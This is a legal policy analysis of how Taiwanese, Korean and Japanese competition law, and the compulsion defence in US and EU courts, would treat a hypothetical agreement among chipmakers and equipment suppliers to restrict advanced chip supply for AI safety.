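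Damages come on top of any fine and, unlike fines, are not capped. Hua and Belfield give the example of a British claim against Mastercard for £14 billion on behalf of 46 million consumers. That claim later settled for £200 million, so a company may pay far less than a claimant demands.

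## Taiwanese, Korean and Japanese law on TSMC, Samsung and the equipment makers

Companies in Taiwan and South Korea can still ask their competition authority to approve a restrictive agreement in advance, as companies in the EU could until 2004. An approved agreement does not breach the national cartel ban, so neither the authority nor a private claimant can challenge it on that ground. Japan abolished its general permissions for recession and rationalisation cartels in 1999 and now offers companies a consultation instead.

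TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix therefore have a clearer way to get approval at home than ASML. But Taiwanese and Korean legislators had costs, efficiency and recessions in mind when they listed the grounds for approval, and neither list includes AI safety.

| | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartel ban | Fair Trade Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act, Article 40 | Antimonopoly Act, Articles 2(6), 3 and 6 |
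| Exemption route | Approval in one of eight categories | Authorisation for one of four purposes | No general exemption; prior consultation |
| Who decides | Taiwan Fair Trade Commission | Korea Fair Trade Commission | Japan Fair Trade Commission |
| Time to decide | Three months, extendable once | 30 days, extendable by 30, plus any public comment period | Normally 30 days |
| How long approval lasts | Up to five years, renewable | As authorised; the Act sets no maximum | No fixed term; a favourable answer covers only the facts described |
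| Maximum penalty for a company | 10 percent of the previous year's total sales | 20 percent of affected sales | 10 percent of affected sales, plus a criminal fine of up to ¥500 million |
| Maximum prison term | Three years, but only after an order to stop | Three years | Five years |

### Whether the equipment makers count as cartel members

Taiwanese cartel law is narrower than European law, under which ASML could be a member of a chip cartel without selling chips. Taiwan's Fair Trade Act, available in English as TIPLO's *Fair Trade Act of 2017* (2017), bans "concerted action", which Article 14 defines as an agreement or understanding among competitors at the same stage of production or marketing. The understanding can concern price, quantity, technology, facilities or customers, and it doesn't have to be legally enforceable.

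Samsung competes at the same stage with TSMC and with SK Hynix. ASML, Tokyo Electron and Nvidia have no competitor among the signatories, so it seems they could sign all four clauses without taking part in a concerted action. Article 20 could still cover some of what they do, because it forbids a company to draw others into a concerted action by coercion, inducement or other improper means. ASML might do that if it promised faster deliveries to foundries that kept to the output cap. The initial fine for this is at most NT$50 million (less than US$2 million).

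Article 40 of Korea's *Monopoly Regulation and Fair Trade Act* prohibits a business from agreeing with "other business entities" to restrict competition unfairly, or causing others to do so. The parties need not compete with one another. The Korean Supreme Court held in 2009 that causing a cartel means instigating it or doing something equivalent, and that merely helping is not enough. A consultancy like AC-Treuhand, which organised meetings for a European cartel, would therefore have had a better defence under Korean law than it had in the EU courts. That defence would help ASML less if ASML signed the agreement itself.

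Japanese law is less settled. Article 2(6) of the Antimonopoly Act covers businesses that "mutually restrict" their activities, and the Tokyo High Court decided in 1953 that these businesses had to be competitors. In a bid-rigging case forty years later, the same court included a company that had not been eligible to bid but had a real say in who won. Tokyo Electron might fall outside Article 2(6) because it makes no chips and would have no output of its own to restrict under clause D (output cap). But it would be taking a considerable risk if it helped to decide how many chips TSMC made.

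### What the Taiwanese commission can approve

In Taiwan, an agreement must fit one of the eight categories in Article 15, and it must also benefit the economy as a whole and be in the public interest.

One of the eight categories covers limits on production, such as the cap in clause D, but only when an economic downturn has left an industry in difficulty or producing too much. Chipmakers in 2026 have the opposite problem, since they cannot make enough. No other category mentions output. The broadest one mentions "operational efficiency", but the parties would have a hard time presenting a cap as an aid to that.

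Clause B (location standard) has much better prospects. Companies can get approval for common specifications that reduce costs, improve quality or increase efficiency. A location check adds to costs, so the parties would have to argue that letting a buyer or regulator verify a chip's location improves its quality. They could also use the broadest category, which includes joint acts required for industrial development or technological innovation. There is a precedent for applying, since three competing laptop makers sought approval in 2006 to develop standard components together, according to the Taiwanese Fair Trade Commission's *Compal Electronics, Asustek Computer and Quanta Computer filed a concerted action application*.

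The commission has recently shown that it can fit a public goal into these old categories. Environmental sustainability is not among the eight, and Taiwan has not changed the list to include it; Wu, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Merger Control 2026*, date the last amendment of the Act to June 2017. Yet in February 2025 the commissioners adopted the Fair Trade Commission's *Guidelines for Concerted Actions of Enterprises in Response to Environmental Sustainability* (2025), which sort joint projects by the colours of a traffic light:

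- Green projects, such as joint training and shared databases on sustainability, are unlikely to cause concern.
- Yellow projects, such as joint purchasing and common specifications, may restrict competition and need approval.
- Red projects include price-fixing, joint decisions on output, and boycotts that keep other companies out of a market.

If the commission treated AI safety the same way, clause B would be yellow and clauses C (refusal to supply) and D would be red. The commission would probably want a political basis before doing so. Its sustainability guidelines open with Taiwan's climate legislation and the target of net-zero emissions by 2050, so it was carrying out a policy that others had already chosen. The Artificial Intelligence Basic Act, which Taiwan's legislature passed in December 2025, lists safety among its principles and might provide that basis. But a general principle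 is much vaguer than an emissions target, and this one doesn't mention chip supply.

In November 2025 the commission gave its first approval under the new approach. It allowed Dell and eleven of its suppliers, including chip companies, to jointly buy about 170 million kilowatt-hours of renewable electricity a year for five years, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026). The problem was that a company that knew how much power its rival was ordering could estimate the rival's costs and how busy its plants were, because a factory's electricity use closely follows its production.

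The applicants solved this by using a consulting firm as an intermediary. Each company sent its needs to the consultant under a pseudonym, the consultant added them up and arranged quotations, and each company then negotiated its own contract through the consultant. The commission nevertheless made it a condition that the companies not exchange sensitive information, including volumes, prices, stocks, trading partners and capacity use, by any means. Taiwan's contribution to the OECD's *Information Sharing in Competition Policy* (2026) describes the scheme in detail.

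Clause A (order reports) could work in much the same way. TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix would report suspicious orders to an independent body, which would look for a buyer splitting its purchases and send back a warning without the quantities. Unlike Dell's consultant, this body would have to reveal some customers' names, because a warning about an unnamed buyer is useless. The commission would therefore have to accept a narrow exception to its usual ban on sharing the identity of trading partners.

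### How Taiwanese approvals work in practice

Few companies use the procedure. The Fair Trade Commission received five applications in 2016, according to Latham & Watkins. Its *Case Statistics on Approvals of Concerted Action* lists nine approvals in force at the end of June 2025, none of them related to chips. Six let importers share ships for corn, soybeans, wheat or barley, and the others concerned freight for public bodies, credit cards and a ferry route.

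The ferry case shows the risk of relying on an approval for more than it covers. From July 2020 the approval let six operators schedule boats and sell tickets jointly on the route to Xiaoliuqiu, an island with no bridge or airport. In December 2022 the six companies in the route's joint operation centre, apparently the same ones, met two rivals to discuss raising fares. The commission found that all eight had formed an illegal cartel. If the commission approved clause B, TSMC and Samsung would still have to make sure that engineers who met to discuss location checks did not go on to discuss how many chips to produce.

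Approval might also take as long as a six-month cap itself, because the commission has three months to decide and can extend that period once. The delay matters less for a standard that lasts many years. The parties could ask for a renewal of up to five years, but the commission could change or withdraw its approval earlier if economic conditions changed or a company went beyond what it had permitted. It must also publish each approval and its conditions.

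Taiwan's legislature could address this by passing another law. Under Article 46, the Fair Trade Act takes precedence over other laws on competition unless their provisions are consistent with its purposes, as Taiwan's commission has also explained to the OECD. A law requiring chipmakers to check their buyers would probably be consistent, but one allowing them to agree on output would be harder to reconcile with an Act meant to protect competition. Legislators would therefore be wise to state in such a law that the Fair Trade Act does not apply.

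### What order reports could reveal

The Taiwanese commission accepts that chip companies have to share a lot of information. Designers and foundries exchange data to reduce faulty chips and get products to market sooner, and in its note to the OECD the commission treats this as a typical case of useful cooperation. But it also warns that a core foundry can become an "information chokepoint" through which competitors coordinate prices or capacity. It doesn't name TSMC, though TSMC seems to fit the description at least as well as any other foundry.

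Under clause A, TSMC would know which chip designers were ordering heavily and might pass some of this information to Nvidia, which competes with them. This exchange between customer and supplier would then help Nvidia predict what AMD or Google was about to sell. The other designers would have reason to complain even if TSMC and Samsung learned nothing useful about each other.

The commission is more suspicious of an information exchange when it is secret or frequent, reveals individual companies' figures or future plans, or involves companies with large market shares. It is less concerned about old or aggregated figures that are public. Clause A would raise most of these concerns because its reports would be confidential, cover individual unfilled orders, and pass among companies with very large shares. Removing prices and quantities from the reports would therefore help more than any statement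 of good intentions.

Monitoring clause D would create further evidence against the parties. Fifteen concrete suppliers in the Taiwanese city of Taoyuan installed cameras at their plants and sent the footage to their trade association, which counted the delivery trucks to check how much each company had sold. The commission regarded them as a hard-core cartel. An arms-control expert would want similar monitoring at TSMC and Samsung, because neither would trust the other to keep to a cap it could not verify, but a competition lawyer would see that monitoring as a way to police a cartel.

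### Korea's four purposes

The Korean authorisation procedure is faster than Taiwan's but has less room for a safety agreement. The Korea Fair Trade Commission can authorise a cartel for industrial restructuring in a recession, for research and development, for the rationalisation of trading terms, or to make small and medium-sized businesses more competitive. The Korean procedure has no equivalent of Taiwan's broadest category.

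A presidential decree adds conditions that the six firms could hardly meet:

- A recession cartel requires serious excess capacity, or production that has become much less efficient or competitive because equipment or methods are obsolete.
- Joint research has to need more investment than one company can manage. Samsung spent about 35 trillion won on research in 2024 and could surely pay for a location check by itself.
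- Rationalised trading terms have to make a clear contribution to productivity, easier trade and consumers' convenience or interests, and be feasible for most companies in the business.
- A cartel of small businesses has to consist entirely of small and medium-sized businesses.

Even if an agreement met one set of conditions, the commission would have to refuse it if it went further than necessary, unfairly harmed consumers or related businesses, discriminated among the parties, or made joining or leaving unfairly difficult. A safety agreement that punished anyone who left might fail the last test, although its supporters would say that it would soon collapse without the penalty.

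The commission has granted few authorisations. In 2010 it let makers of ready-mixed concrete cooperate on quality control and research, but not divide orders among themselves. That decision is a fair guide to how it might treat the example agreement. It may let competitors cooperate on how to make or check a product, but not decide together how much each will sell.

Clause B may not need authorisation. Article 40 covers agreements on the types and standards of goods, but it forbids only those that restrict competition unfairly. An open standard that a chipmaker could adopt, improve or ignore would have a good chance of being allowed. Clause B as written is riskier because all six firms promise to use the standard.

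Another possible exemption is Article 116, which covers legitimate acts that a business performs under other statutes. The Korean Supreme Court applies it only to acts that are necessary under a statute that makes a specific exception to free competition. Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on AI companies but does not tell chipmakers whom to supply, so it would not protect clause C. The National Assembly could pass a law that would protect it. If a ministry drafted that law, Article 120 would require it to consult the competition authority beforehand, which would at least reveal the authority's objections early.

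The authority's recent statements about AI concern competition and innovation. In a December 2025 briefing to the president, it promised stricter enforcement against collusion and a review of regulations that may hinder AI innovation, with the aim of lowering barriers to entry, according to MLex's *South Korea to intensify monitoring of digital platforms, collusion in 2026* (2025). If six large suppliers asked the authority for permission to refuse customers, they would be proposing a new barrier to entry soon after it promised to work on lowering them.

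### Samsung and SK Hynix as rivals

Samsung and SK Hynix are the pair in the agreement that raises the most difficulty under Korean competition law, because both are Korean and together they hold most of the market for high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

Samsung has been gaining ground on SK Hynix in that market. If clause D covered memory and held each company at its current output, it would stop Samsung from catching up. Micron, which is not a party, could go on expanding and take customers from both. Setting different limits would not avoid the problem, because the two Korean companies would then be negotiating their future market shares.

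The parties could leave memory out and cap only processors. SK Hynix would then not have to restrict its output, although demand for HBM would fall with the number of processors. Article 40 also forbids agreements that hinder companies from building or extending facilities, so the parties could not limit memory output by jointly postponing new plants instead.

Clause A is risky for Samsung and SK Hynix too. Since an amendment took effect on December 30, 2021, Korean law has treated some exchanges of information as cartels in themselves. The relevant information includes prices, costs, output, stocks, quantities sold or delivered, and terms of trade. A buyer's name is not on the list, so the two companies could probably warn each other about a suspected shell company if they said nothing about the size or terms of its order. If they included quantities, the competition authority could also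 presume from the exchange that they had agreed to limit output.

The Korean authority takes these cases seriously. *FTC chief introduces plan to lift cap on cartel whistleblower rewards* (Yang, 2026) reports that the authority's chairman, Ju Byung-ki, presented one to other authorities at the OECD in June 2026. The companies in that case had exchanged loan-to-value ratios, which compare the size of a loan with the value of the property that secures it. Knowing these ratios helps a lender predict how much its rivals will offer, even though the ratios are not prices. Information on HBM orders would be just as useful to a memory maker deciding how hard to bargain with Nvidia.

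SK Hynix would also have legal trouble in Korea if it refused customers on its own. Korean law presumes a company is dominant if it has at least half of a market, or if it has at least 10 percent and the top three companies together have at least 75 percent. The three HBM makers have nearly the whole market, so all three would meet the second test if the authority defined the market as HBM worldwide. SK Hynix could therefore face the presumption even if Samsung overtook it. A dominant company that abuses its position risks a surcharge of up to 6 percent of the relevant sales.

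### Japan's public-interest exception

Article 3 of Japan's Antimonopoly Act forbids any "unreasonable restraint of trade". Article 2(6) defines this as an agreement by which businesses fix prices or limit production, technology, products, facilities or customers and so substantially restrain competition "contrary to the public interest". The last phrase seems to let companies defend a safety agreement by arguing that its restrictions serve the public.

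The Supreme Court explained the phrase "contrary to the public interest" in February 1984. Oil companies had agreed on price increases during the crisis of 1973 and argued, among other things, that their conduct was not against the public interest. The court held that a restraint of competition is normally contrary to the public interest because the Act protects free competition. It allowed exceptions when an agreement's benefits outweigh its harm so clearly that the agreement does not really conflict with the Act's ultimate aims of protecting consumers and promoting the healthy development of the economy. The oil companies' conduct did not qualify, and the court upheld most of the convictions.

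Japanese law is more generous here than American law, which did not let engineers defend a ban on competitive bidding on public safety grounds. A Japanese court could consider evidence that a chip cap prevented a catastrophe. But the parties would need to show that six months of scarcity produced a large benefit, which would be difficult because, as in Europe, nobody can measure the change in risk.

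A 1997 case about toy guns better shows how the exception works for safety. An association of air-gun makers had set a limit on the guns' power. When Digicon, a non-member, sold a gun that exceeded the limit, the association got wholesalers and shops to stop dealing with the company. The Tokyo District Court accepted that safety was a proper aim and that the limit was reasonable. It still awarded Digicon damages, partly because the association had done nothing about members whose guns were too powerful.

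Clause C is very similar. A Japanese court might accept independent safety testing as a proper aim and then ask whether the chipmakers applied the rule to everyone. If they cut off a small developer that refused testing but kept supplying Google after a disputed evaluation, they would probably lose. Nvidia's and ASML's investments in AI companies would make that question harder to avoid. The parties would have a stronger case if an outside body chose the tests and decided who had passed, but the court could still ask whether cutting off all supply was proportionate.

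### The rule on international agreements

Article 6 of the Antimonopoly Act forbids Japanese businesses from entering international agreements that contain an unreasonable restraint of trade or an unfair trade practice. Tokyo Electron could therefore break the law by signing such an agreement, even if no one had carried it out yet. Unfair trade practices include some restrictions between supplier and customer, so Article 6 could apply to Tokyo Electron even if Article 2(6) covered only competitors.

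Japan's authority can use Article 6 against the Japanese party alone. In 1970 it ordered the Japanese company Amano to remove restrictions from a contract with Novo, a Danish enzyme maker. The Supreme Court held in 1975 that Novo could not challenge the order because the order did not bind it. If the authority objected to clause C, it could likewise order Tokyo Electron to withdraw from the agreement, without starting proceedings against ASML or TSMC. The agreement could then lose a party without the others having standing to challenge the order.

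Tokyo Electron would have more freedom to impose its own conditions. In December 2025 the Japan Fair Trade Commission and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry published examples of a large company asking smaller business partners to take cybersecurity measures, and presented them as unproblematic, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026). Asking foundries to keep its machines from smugglers would be close to these examples. Refusing to supply a foundry because of its customers would go much further. Tokyo Electron has about nine-tenths of the market for coating and developing machines, so the rules against monopolisation would also apply to it.

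### Japan's guidance on economic security

Japanese companies have complained that a vague fear of cartel law keeps them from discussing foreign takeovers, technology leaks and shortages with each other. American AI companies make a similar complaint about discussing safety. The Japanese government responded with guidance instead of an exemption. The Japan Fair Trade Commission's *Casebook on Economic Security and the Antimonopoly Act* (2025), published with the economy and transport ministries, analyzes 15 hypothetical cases, two of which concern electronic devices and advanced materials.

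The casebook is useful for clause B. Under it, competitors may discuss which technologies they should keep from leaking abroad, and for what uses. But if they also agree on the content or level of their technology in a way that harms competition, they could be forming a cartel that restricts technology. TSMC and Samsung could therefore agree that location checks are worth having and discuss which threats the checks should resist. An agreement not to offer stronger checks than each other would be legally risky, as a similar agreement was for the German carmakers.

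The guidance is stricter on clause A than its general rule suggests. That rule allows companies to exchange information that does not concern important means of competition, such as price, quantity or customers. In a case about trade complaints, however, the guidance lists the details of particular transactions or inquiries from users as information that needs care, and this includes suspicious orders. The remedy is a "clean team" of outside advisers and employees who have no part in the competing business. The team could compare the orders and tell the sales department only whether to accept one.

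The Japanese authority allows the most cooperation in an emergency. If a shock is as disruptive as the Great East Japan Earthquake of 2011, companies may share information on quantities and sources of critical raw materials and buy them jointly, according to Japan's contribution to the OECD's *National Security Considerations in Competition Enforcement* (2026). They have to stop as soon as the severe shortage is over. Even if dangerous AI is also an emergency, this exception does not seem to fit clause D, because it lets companies work together to keep production going and clause D would have them reduce it.

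None of this guidance deals with AI safety, and the authority reserves the right to judge each case on its facts. A company can get a firmer answer through prior consultation. It describes its plan, agrees to publication, and normally receives a written reply within 30 days. If the authority finds no problem, it will not take action over the plan as described. A court hearing a claim for damages could still disagree, so the protection is closer to a European guidance letter than to a Taiwanese approval. Prior consultation would suit clauses A and B, where the main risk is an investigation. It would not help with clause D, which the authority would refuse to clear.

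Not everyone agrees that competition officials should make these judgments. According to the OECD's summary, Business at OECD, which represents employers, argued at the meeting for which Japan wrote its note that governments should leave security assessments to specialised bodies, because the assessments rest on intelligence that companies cannot see or challenge. The argument was mostly about mergers, but it applies with some force to Taiwan's procedure, in which competition officials would have to decide whether a safety agreement was in the public interest. Those officials can consult other ministries, and a published opinion from an AI safety institute would probably carry more weight than anything the chipmakers submitted.

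### The four clauses under the three laws

| Clause | Taiwan | South Korea | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (order reports) | Possible through an independent body; approval advisable because reports name customers | Probably lawful with names only; risky with quantities or terms | Probably lawful with a clean team |
| B (location standard) | Good candidate for approval | Probably lawful if open and optional; authorisation unlikely | Probably lawful if open and optional; consultation advisable |
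| C (refusal to supply) | Boycott; approval very unlikely | Unlawful limit on customers; no suitable purpose for authorisation | Probably unlawful unless proportionate and applied to everyone alike |
| D (output cap) | Unlawful; approval possible only in a downturn | Unlawful; authorisation possible only in a recession | Unlawful unless the 1984 exception applies |

The parties might try to avoid the problem with clause D by signing nothing. TSMC could announce that it was slowing production for safety reasons, and Samsung could follow a week later. Each would say it had decided on its own.

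In Taiwan the commission can infer an understanding between competitors from market conditions, costs and whether the conduct makes business sense, but how much it has to prove is in dispute. When two suppliers of medical oxygen raised their prices, the commission inferred an understanding from messages to distributors and earlier contacts between the companies. The Taipei High Administrative Court annulled the decision, holding that an understanding had to be the only reasonable explanation for the companies' conduct. The commission has appealed, arguing that a reasonable inference is enough.

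TSMC and Samsung would be in a weak position under either standard. A chipmaker rarely has reason to turn away orders in a boom unless it expects its rival to do the same. Sincere concern about AI would be another explanation, but the companies would need internal documents to support it. Making the announcements in public would not rule out collusion, since the Taiwanese commission has said that companies can collude through press releases and earnings reports. The Korean authority can presume an agreement if the circumstances make one reasonably probable. Those circumstances include contacts between the companies, and clauses A and B would involve years of meetings.

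### What a breach would cost

The three maximum penalties are hard to compare because each authority applies its percentage to a different figure. In Taiwan, the fine for a serious violation can reach 10 percent of a company's total sales in the previous year, and a cap on advanced chips would surely count as serious. TSMC's revenue in 2025 was about NT$3.8 trillion, so it could be fined up to NT$380 billion, roughly $12 billion. In an ordinary case, the limit for a first fine is NT$50 million.

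Korea and Japan base fines only on the sales that the cartel affected while it lasted. If a cap lasted six months and sales were steady, Korea's 20 percent rate would produce a fine of 10 percent of a year's affected sales, and Japan's 10 percent rate would produce a fine of 5 percent. The fine under the European formula could reach 40 percent.

Korean fines have become more predictable and much higher. In April 2026 the authority raised the minimum starting rate for a very serious cartel from 10.5 to 18 percent of affected sales, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Fair Trade Commission issued notice on detailed standards for imposing surcharges* (2026). If clause D affected 10 trillion won of SK Hynix's sales, the calculation would start at 1.8 trillion won or more, and the maximum under the Act would be 2 trillion. The authority can also double the surcharge for a company that colludes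 again within ten years, according to the law firm Shin & Kim, but the DRAM cartel that ended in 2002 is too old to count. For ASML and Tokyo Electron, which sell no chips, the Korean maximum would probably be 4 billion won, a few million dollars.

Managers' risk of prosecution also differs by country. In Taiwan, prosecutors can act only if a company ignores an order to stop or repeats the offence after receiving one, and a six-month cap might end before the commission issued that order. In Korea and Japan, managers can be imprisoned for a first offence, but prosecutors need a complaint from the competition authority. Korea's Prosecutor General can require the authority to file one.

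Customers could also sue. Courts in both Taiwan and Korea can award up to three times the loss caused by a cartel, though in Taiwan only if the violation was intentional. Companies that signed clause D would have difficulty arguing that a violation was unintentional.

Members of ordinary cartels can limit these losses by confessing, as Samsung did in the European screen case, and all three Asian authorities have programmes for those that do. Korea gives full immunity from surcharges only to a company that comes forward while the authority still lacks sufficient evidence. The parties to a safety agreement would probably publish it to show good faith, which would give the authority the main evidence from the first day.

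## When a government's order excuses conduct under another country's law

A chipmaker that broke one country's competition law might argue that it is not liable because another country's government ordered the conduct. This is the compulsion defence, which American lawyers call foreign sovereign compulsion and European lawyers call state coercion.

Governments also have ways to get firms to act together that are milder than orders, but firms under investigation tend to describe these as orders too. The table shows how the differences matter for clause D (output cap).

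| What the government does | Example | Usual result abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Orders the conduct | Taiwan fixes TSMC's output by decree | A defence, if the decree left TSMC no choice |
| Authorises it | The United States exempts a cap that the firms agree on | No compulsion defence, but perhaps a lower fine in the EU |
| Encourages it | A Korean minister urges Samsung to slow down | No compulsion defence, but perhaps a lower fine in the EU |
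| Leaves it unpunished | The Dutch competition authority decides not to investigate ASML | No compulsion defence |

The July 2026 bill in Congress would allow companies to join the example agreement but would not require them to. It would therefore do little to protect TSMC before Taiwan's competition authority or ASML before the European Commission, since both companies could obey every country's law by staying out of the agreement. The American wood pulp exporters could likewise have obeyed both US and European law by competing with each other.

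### The defence in American courts

The clearest American example is *Interamerican Refining v. Texaco Maracaibo* (1970), which, like clause C, involved a refusal to supply. Oil companies in Venezuela stopped selling crude to an American refiner because the Venezuelan authorities had forbidden the sales. A federal court in Delaware rejected the refiner's claim, reasoning that companies with no choice but to obey are in effect carrying out the government's own act.

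A government appointment does not by itself excuse a company's conduct. In *Continental Ore* (1962), Canada had made a subsidiary of Union Carbide its only wartime buyer of vanadium, a metal used to harden steel. A competitor said the subsidiary had used this position to shut it out of Canada. The US Supreme Court allowed the claim to proceed because nothing suggested that Canadian officials had ordered the exclusion or would have approved of it.

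In guidelines issued in 2017, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission described when they accept the defence. The firm must have faced severe penalties for disobeying, and the government must have acted as a public authority rather than as a trader. The defence also normally covers only conduct that the firm can carry out entirely within that government's territory. A South Korean order could thus excuse a cut at Samsung's factories in Korea but not at those in Texas. Taiwan's unusual diplomatic status should not matter, because the Taiwan Relations Act of 1979 requires American courts to treat it like any other foreign government.

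American courts apply a looser test to US states than to foreign governments. Since 1985, a company has been able to defend conduct that follows a state's clearly expressed policy and is actively supervised by the state, even if the state did not compel it. Texas could therefore protect a cartel by authorising and supervising it, whereas Taiwan would have to order companies to form one.

A related rule, the act of state doctrine, prevents American courts from declaring a foreign government's official acts in its own territory invalid. In 1981 an appeals court relied on it to dismiss a trade union's price-fixing suit against OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, whose members had limited their own production. The Supreme Court kept the doctrine narrow in *Kirkpatrick* (1990). It let a company sue a competitor accused of bribing Nigerian officials to win a contract, because the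 claim could be decided without ruling on the contract's validity.

If Taiwan cut TSMC's production by decree, this doctrine would be an obstacle for a buyer who challenged the decree itself. It probably would not be one for a buyer who sued over an earlier understanding between TSMC and Samsung, since a court could find the understanding unlawful without ruling against the decree.

### How far a court believes a foreign government

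If Taiwan's economy ministry told an American court that TSMC had been required to cut production, the court would have to decide whether to believe the ministry. The leading case on that question concerned the sale of vitamin C.

In *Animal Sci. Prods. v. Hebei Welcome Pharma. Co. Ltd* (2021), a case before the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit, American companies that bought vitamin C in bulk accused four Chinese exporters of conspiring to raise prices and restrict supply. The exporters admitted fixing prices but argued that Chinese law required it. China's Ministry of Commerce supported them in court. Cleary Gottlieb's *Second Circuit Dismisses Antitrust Claims Against Chinese Pharmaceutical Companies* (2021) calls this the Chinese government's first official appearance in an American court. The ministry said that exporters had to coordinate through a chamber of commerce that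 it supervised, and that the chamber checked the price in each contract before the goods could be exported.

Other evidence cast doubt on the ministry's account. China had told the World Trade Organization (WTO) that it stopped administering vitamin C exports at the end of 2001, and the chamber had described the exporters' arrangement as voluntary. The trial judge did not accept the ministry's account, and a jury found for the buyers in 2013. With triple damages, the judgment against Hebei Welcome and an affiliated company was about $148 million.

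The appeals court reversed in 2016. It thought that once a foreign government had appeared and given a reasonable account of its own law, American judges had to accept it. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed in *Animal Science Products v. Hebei Welcome* (2018). Judges must give such an account respectful consideration, but it does not bind them. How much weight it deserves depends on:

- how clear, thorough and well supported it is
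- its context and purpose
- how transparent the country's legal system is
- the role and authority of the official or body that gives it
- whether it is consistent with what the government said before.

The appeals court reconsidered the ministry's account on this basis and, by two votes to one, accepted it again. It found a true conflict, meaning that the exporters could not have obeyed both Chinese and American law, and ordered the case dismissed in August 2021. It relied on comity, the restraint a court shows out of respect for another state's laws and interests, rather than the compulsion defence. This mattered to the exporters because many lower courts had required a defendant to show that it risked punishment at home, and the appeals court dropped this condition from the comity test, according to Jones Day's *Second Circuit—Once Again—Overturns on Comity Grounds Multimillion-Dollar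 Price-Fixing Judgment* (2021).

*Divined Comity* (2023), an article in a Fordham law journal, calls the outcome "a grave precedent" for American plaintiffs. The exporters had admitted the cartel, yet the buyers recovered nothing from the companies that won the appeal. The criticism has force because a government whose exporters profit from high prices has an obvious reason to say it required those prices. But without this excuse, a company that really is under orders would have to choose which country's law to break.

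The 2018 list suggests that a decree Taiwan published before the cap began would be much stronger evidence for TSMC than a letter a ministry wrote after the first lawsuit. It would also help if Taiwan had described the measure the same way to its trading partners.

### The European rule

EU competition law reaches a similar result by different reasoning. Article 101 applies only to what companies do on their own initiative. The Court of Justice explained in *Ladbroke* (1997) that the article does not apply if national law requires the anticompetitive conduct or removes every possibility of competing. If the law leaves some room to compete, Article 101 still applies to what companies choose to do within it.

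The European Court of Justice's 2003 judgment in *Consorzio Industrie Fiammiferi* (*CIF*) added a complication for governments inside the EU. Italy had created a consortium of match manufacturers by royal decree in 1923 and given it a monopoly. Manufacturers had to join, and they held most of the seats on the committee that divided production among them. After a German match manufacturer complained that it had trouble selling in Italy, the Italian competition authority found that the law had required some of the consortium's conduct and only made other conduct easier, and that the consortium had done the rest on its own initiative.

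The court held that a member state may not require or favour cartels that Article 101 forbids. A national competition authority must therefore disregard any law that does so. It cannot fine companies for past conduct that the law required, but it can fine them if they continue after its decision to disregard the law becomes final. If the law only encouraged or facilitated the cartel, the authority can fine past conduct too, though it must take the legal background into account.

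### Airlines that blamed governments outside the EU

The European courts have since tested claims about orders from Asian governments, including Japan's and South Korea's. Macfarlanes' *Final boarding call* reports that the European Commission fined 19 airlines a total of €776 million in 2017 for coordinating fuel and security surcharges on air freight and refusing to pay commission on those surcharges. SAS Cargo, one of the airlines, argued that several governments had required this coordination on flights from their countries.

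In 2022, the General Court of the European Union, the lower of the two EU courts, held that a company making this claim has to prove it was compelled. A company normally does so by showing that a law was binding, but it can also rely on "irresistible pressures" from the authorities, such as a threat of measures that would cause it substantial losses. The same test applies to laws inside and outside the EU.

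Hong Kong's aviation authority had told the Commission in a letter that, for surcharges linked to a fuel price index, it had required the carriers to agree on the details of their joint applications and then to charge the approved amount. The defence still failed because the letter did not show that a carrier had to use the index, and SAS Cargo could not prove that the authority would have refused an individual application for a fixed surcharge.

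SAS Cargo's evidence about Japan was weaker because most of it came from the airlines rather than the Japanese aviation bureau. One item was a telex sent more than three years before the infringement began. Some of Japan's aviation treaties directed airlines to agree on prices, but only the airlines designated for a particular route. The treaties did not cover general discussions among many carriers flying to different countries. The claims about South Korea, India, Singapore and Brazil also failed.

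On July 20, 2005, Thailand's Department of Aviation set the fuel surcharge and instructed all carriers to apply it. The General Court annulled the Commission's finding on fuel surcharges for flights from Thailand, but only for the period from that date. Earlier coordination remained illegal, as did coordination on anything else. The defence succeeded even though the department had acted at one carrier's request, so chipmakers could ask a government for an order without automatically losing the defence.

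SAS Cargo appealed, arguing that regulation or encouragement by a non-EU government should be enough to excuse a company's conduct. The Court of Justice rejected this argument in February 2026. Companies must prove that the foreign law required their conduct rather than merely encouraged it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Monthly Case Law Digest* (2026).

In the airlines' case, the General Court also said that international law lets the EU rely on qualified effects even if the country where the conduct took place authorised it for its own political reasons. SAS Cargo had argued that punishing its coordination in countries that had chosen to permit it would interfere in those countries' affairs. The court's reasoning also applies to the argument that Europe should respect a US exemption to avoid interfering in US affairs.

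Macfarlanes notes that a government's encouragement or authorisation may still reduce a company's fine. The Commission took 15 percent off the airlines' fines because regulation in the sector could encourage them to coordinate. If TSMC relied on a US exemption, it could hope for a similar reduction, but it would still have to end the agreement and could face claims for damages.

### The 1986 Semiconductor Agreement

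Hong Kong's letter and Thailand's instruction were in writing, but governments can put heavy pressure on chipmakers without issuing a legal order, as Japan did in the 1980s.

Japanese companies then led the world in memory chips, and American competitors accused them of selling below cost. In September 1986 the US and Japanese governments signed the Semiconductor Agreement. The United States suspended its anti-dumping cases, and the Japanese makers accepted minimum prices for their American sales. The US Commerce Department calculated these prices from each company's costs. Japan also promised to monitor prices in other countries so that Japanese chips would not undercut American companies there.

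Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) relied mainly on administrative guidance, which consists of official requests that are not binding in themselves. It repeatedly asked chipmakers not to export below cost. Exporters had to report their prices, and the ministry monitored each company's costs and prices. It also issued supply and demand forecasts to steer production, and in early 1987 it pressed the companies to make fewer memory chips. The US government thought Japan was still doing too little, and that April it put 100 percent tariffs on about $300 million of Japanese goods.

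European buyers faced higher prices under an arrangement Europe had not joined. The European Community complained under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the treaty that preceded the WTO and is now part of its rules. Article XI forbids most restrictions on exports other than taxes. Japan answered that it had not restricted exports, since companies were free to ignore the ministry's requests.

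A GATT panel rejected this answer in 1988. It held that non-binding requests count as a government restriction if companies have strong enough incentives to follow them and if the restriction essentially depends on government action. MITI's requests met both conditions when combined with the reporting, monitoring and forecasts. The panel saw little practical difference between this system and formal export control.

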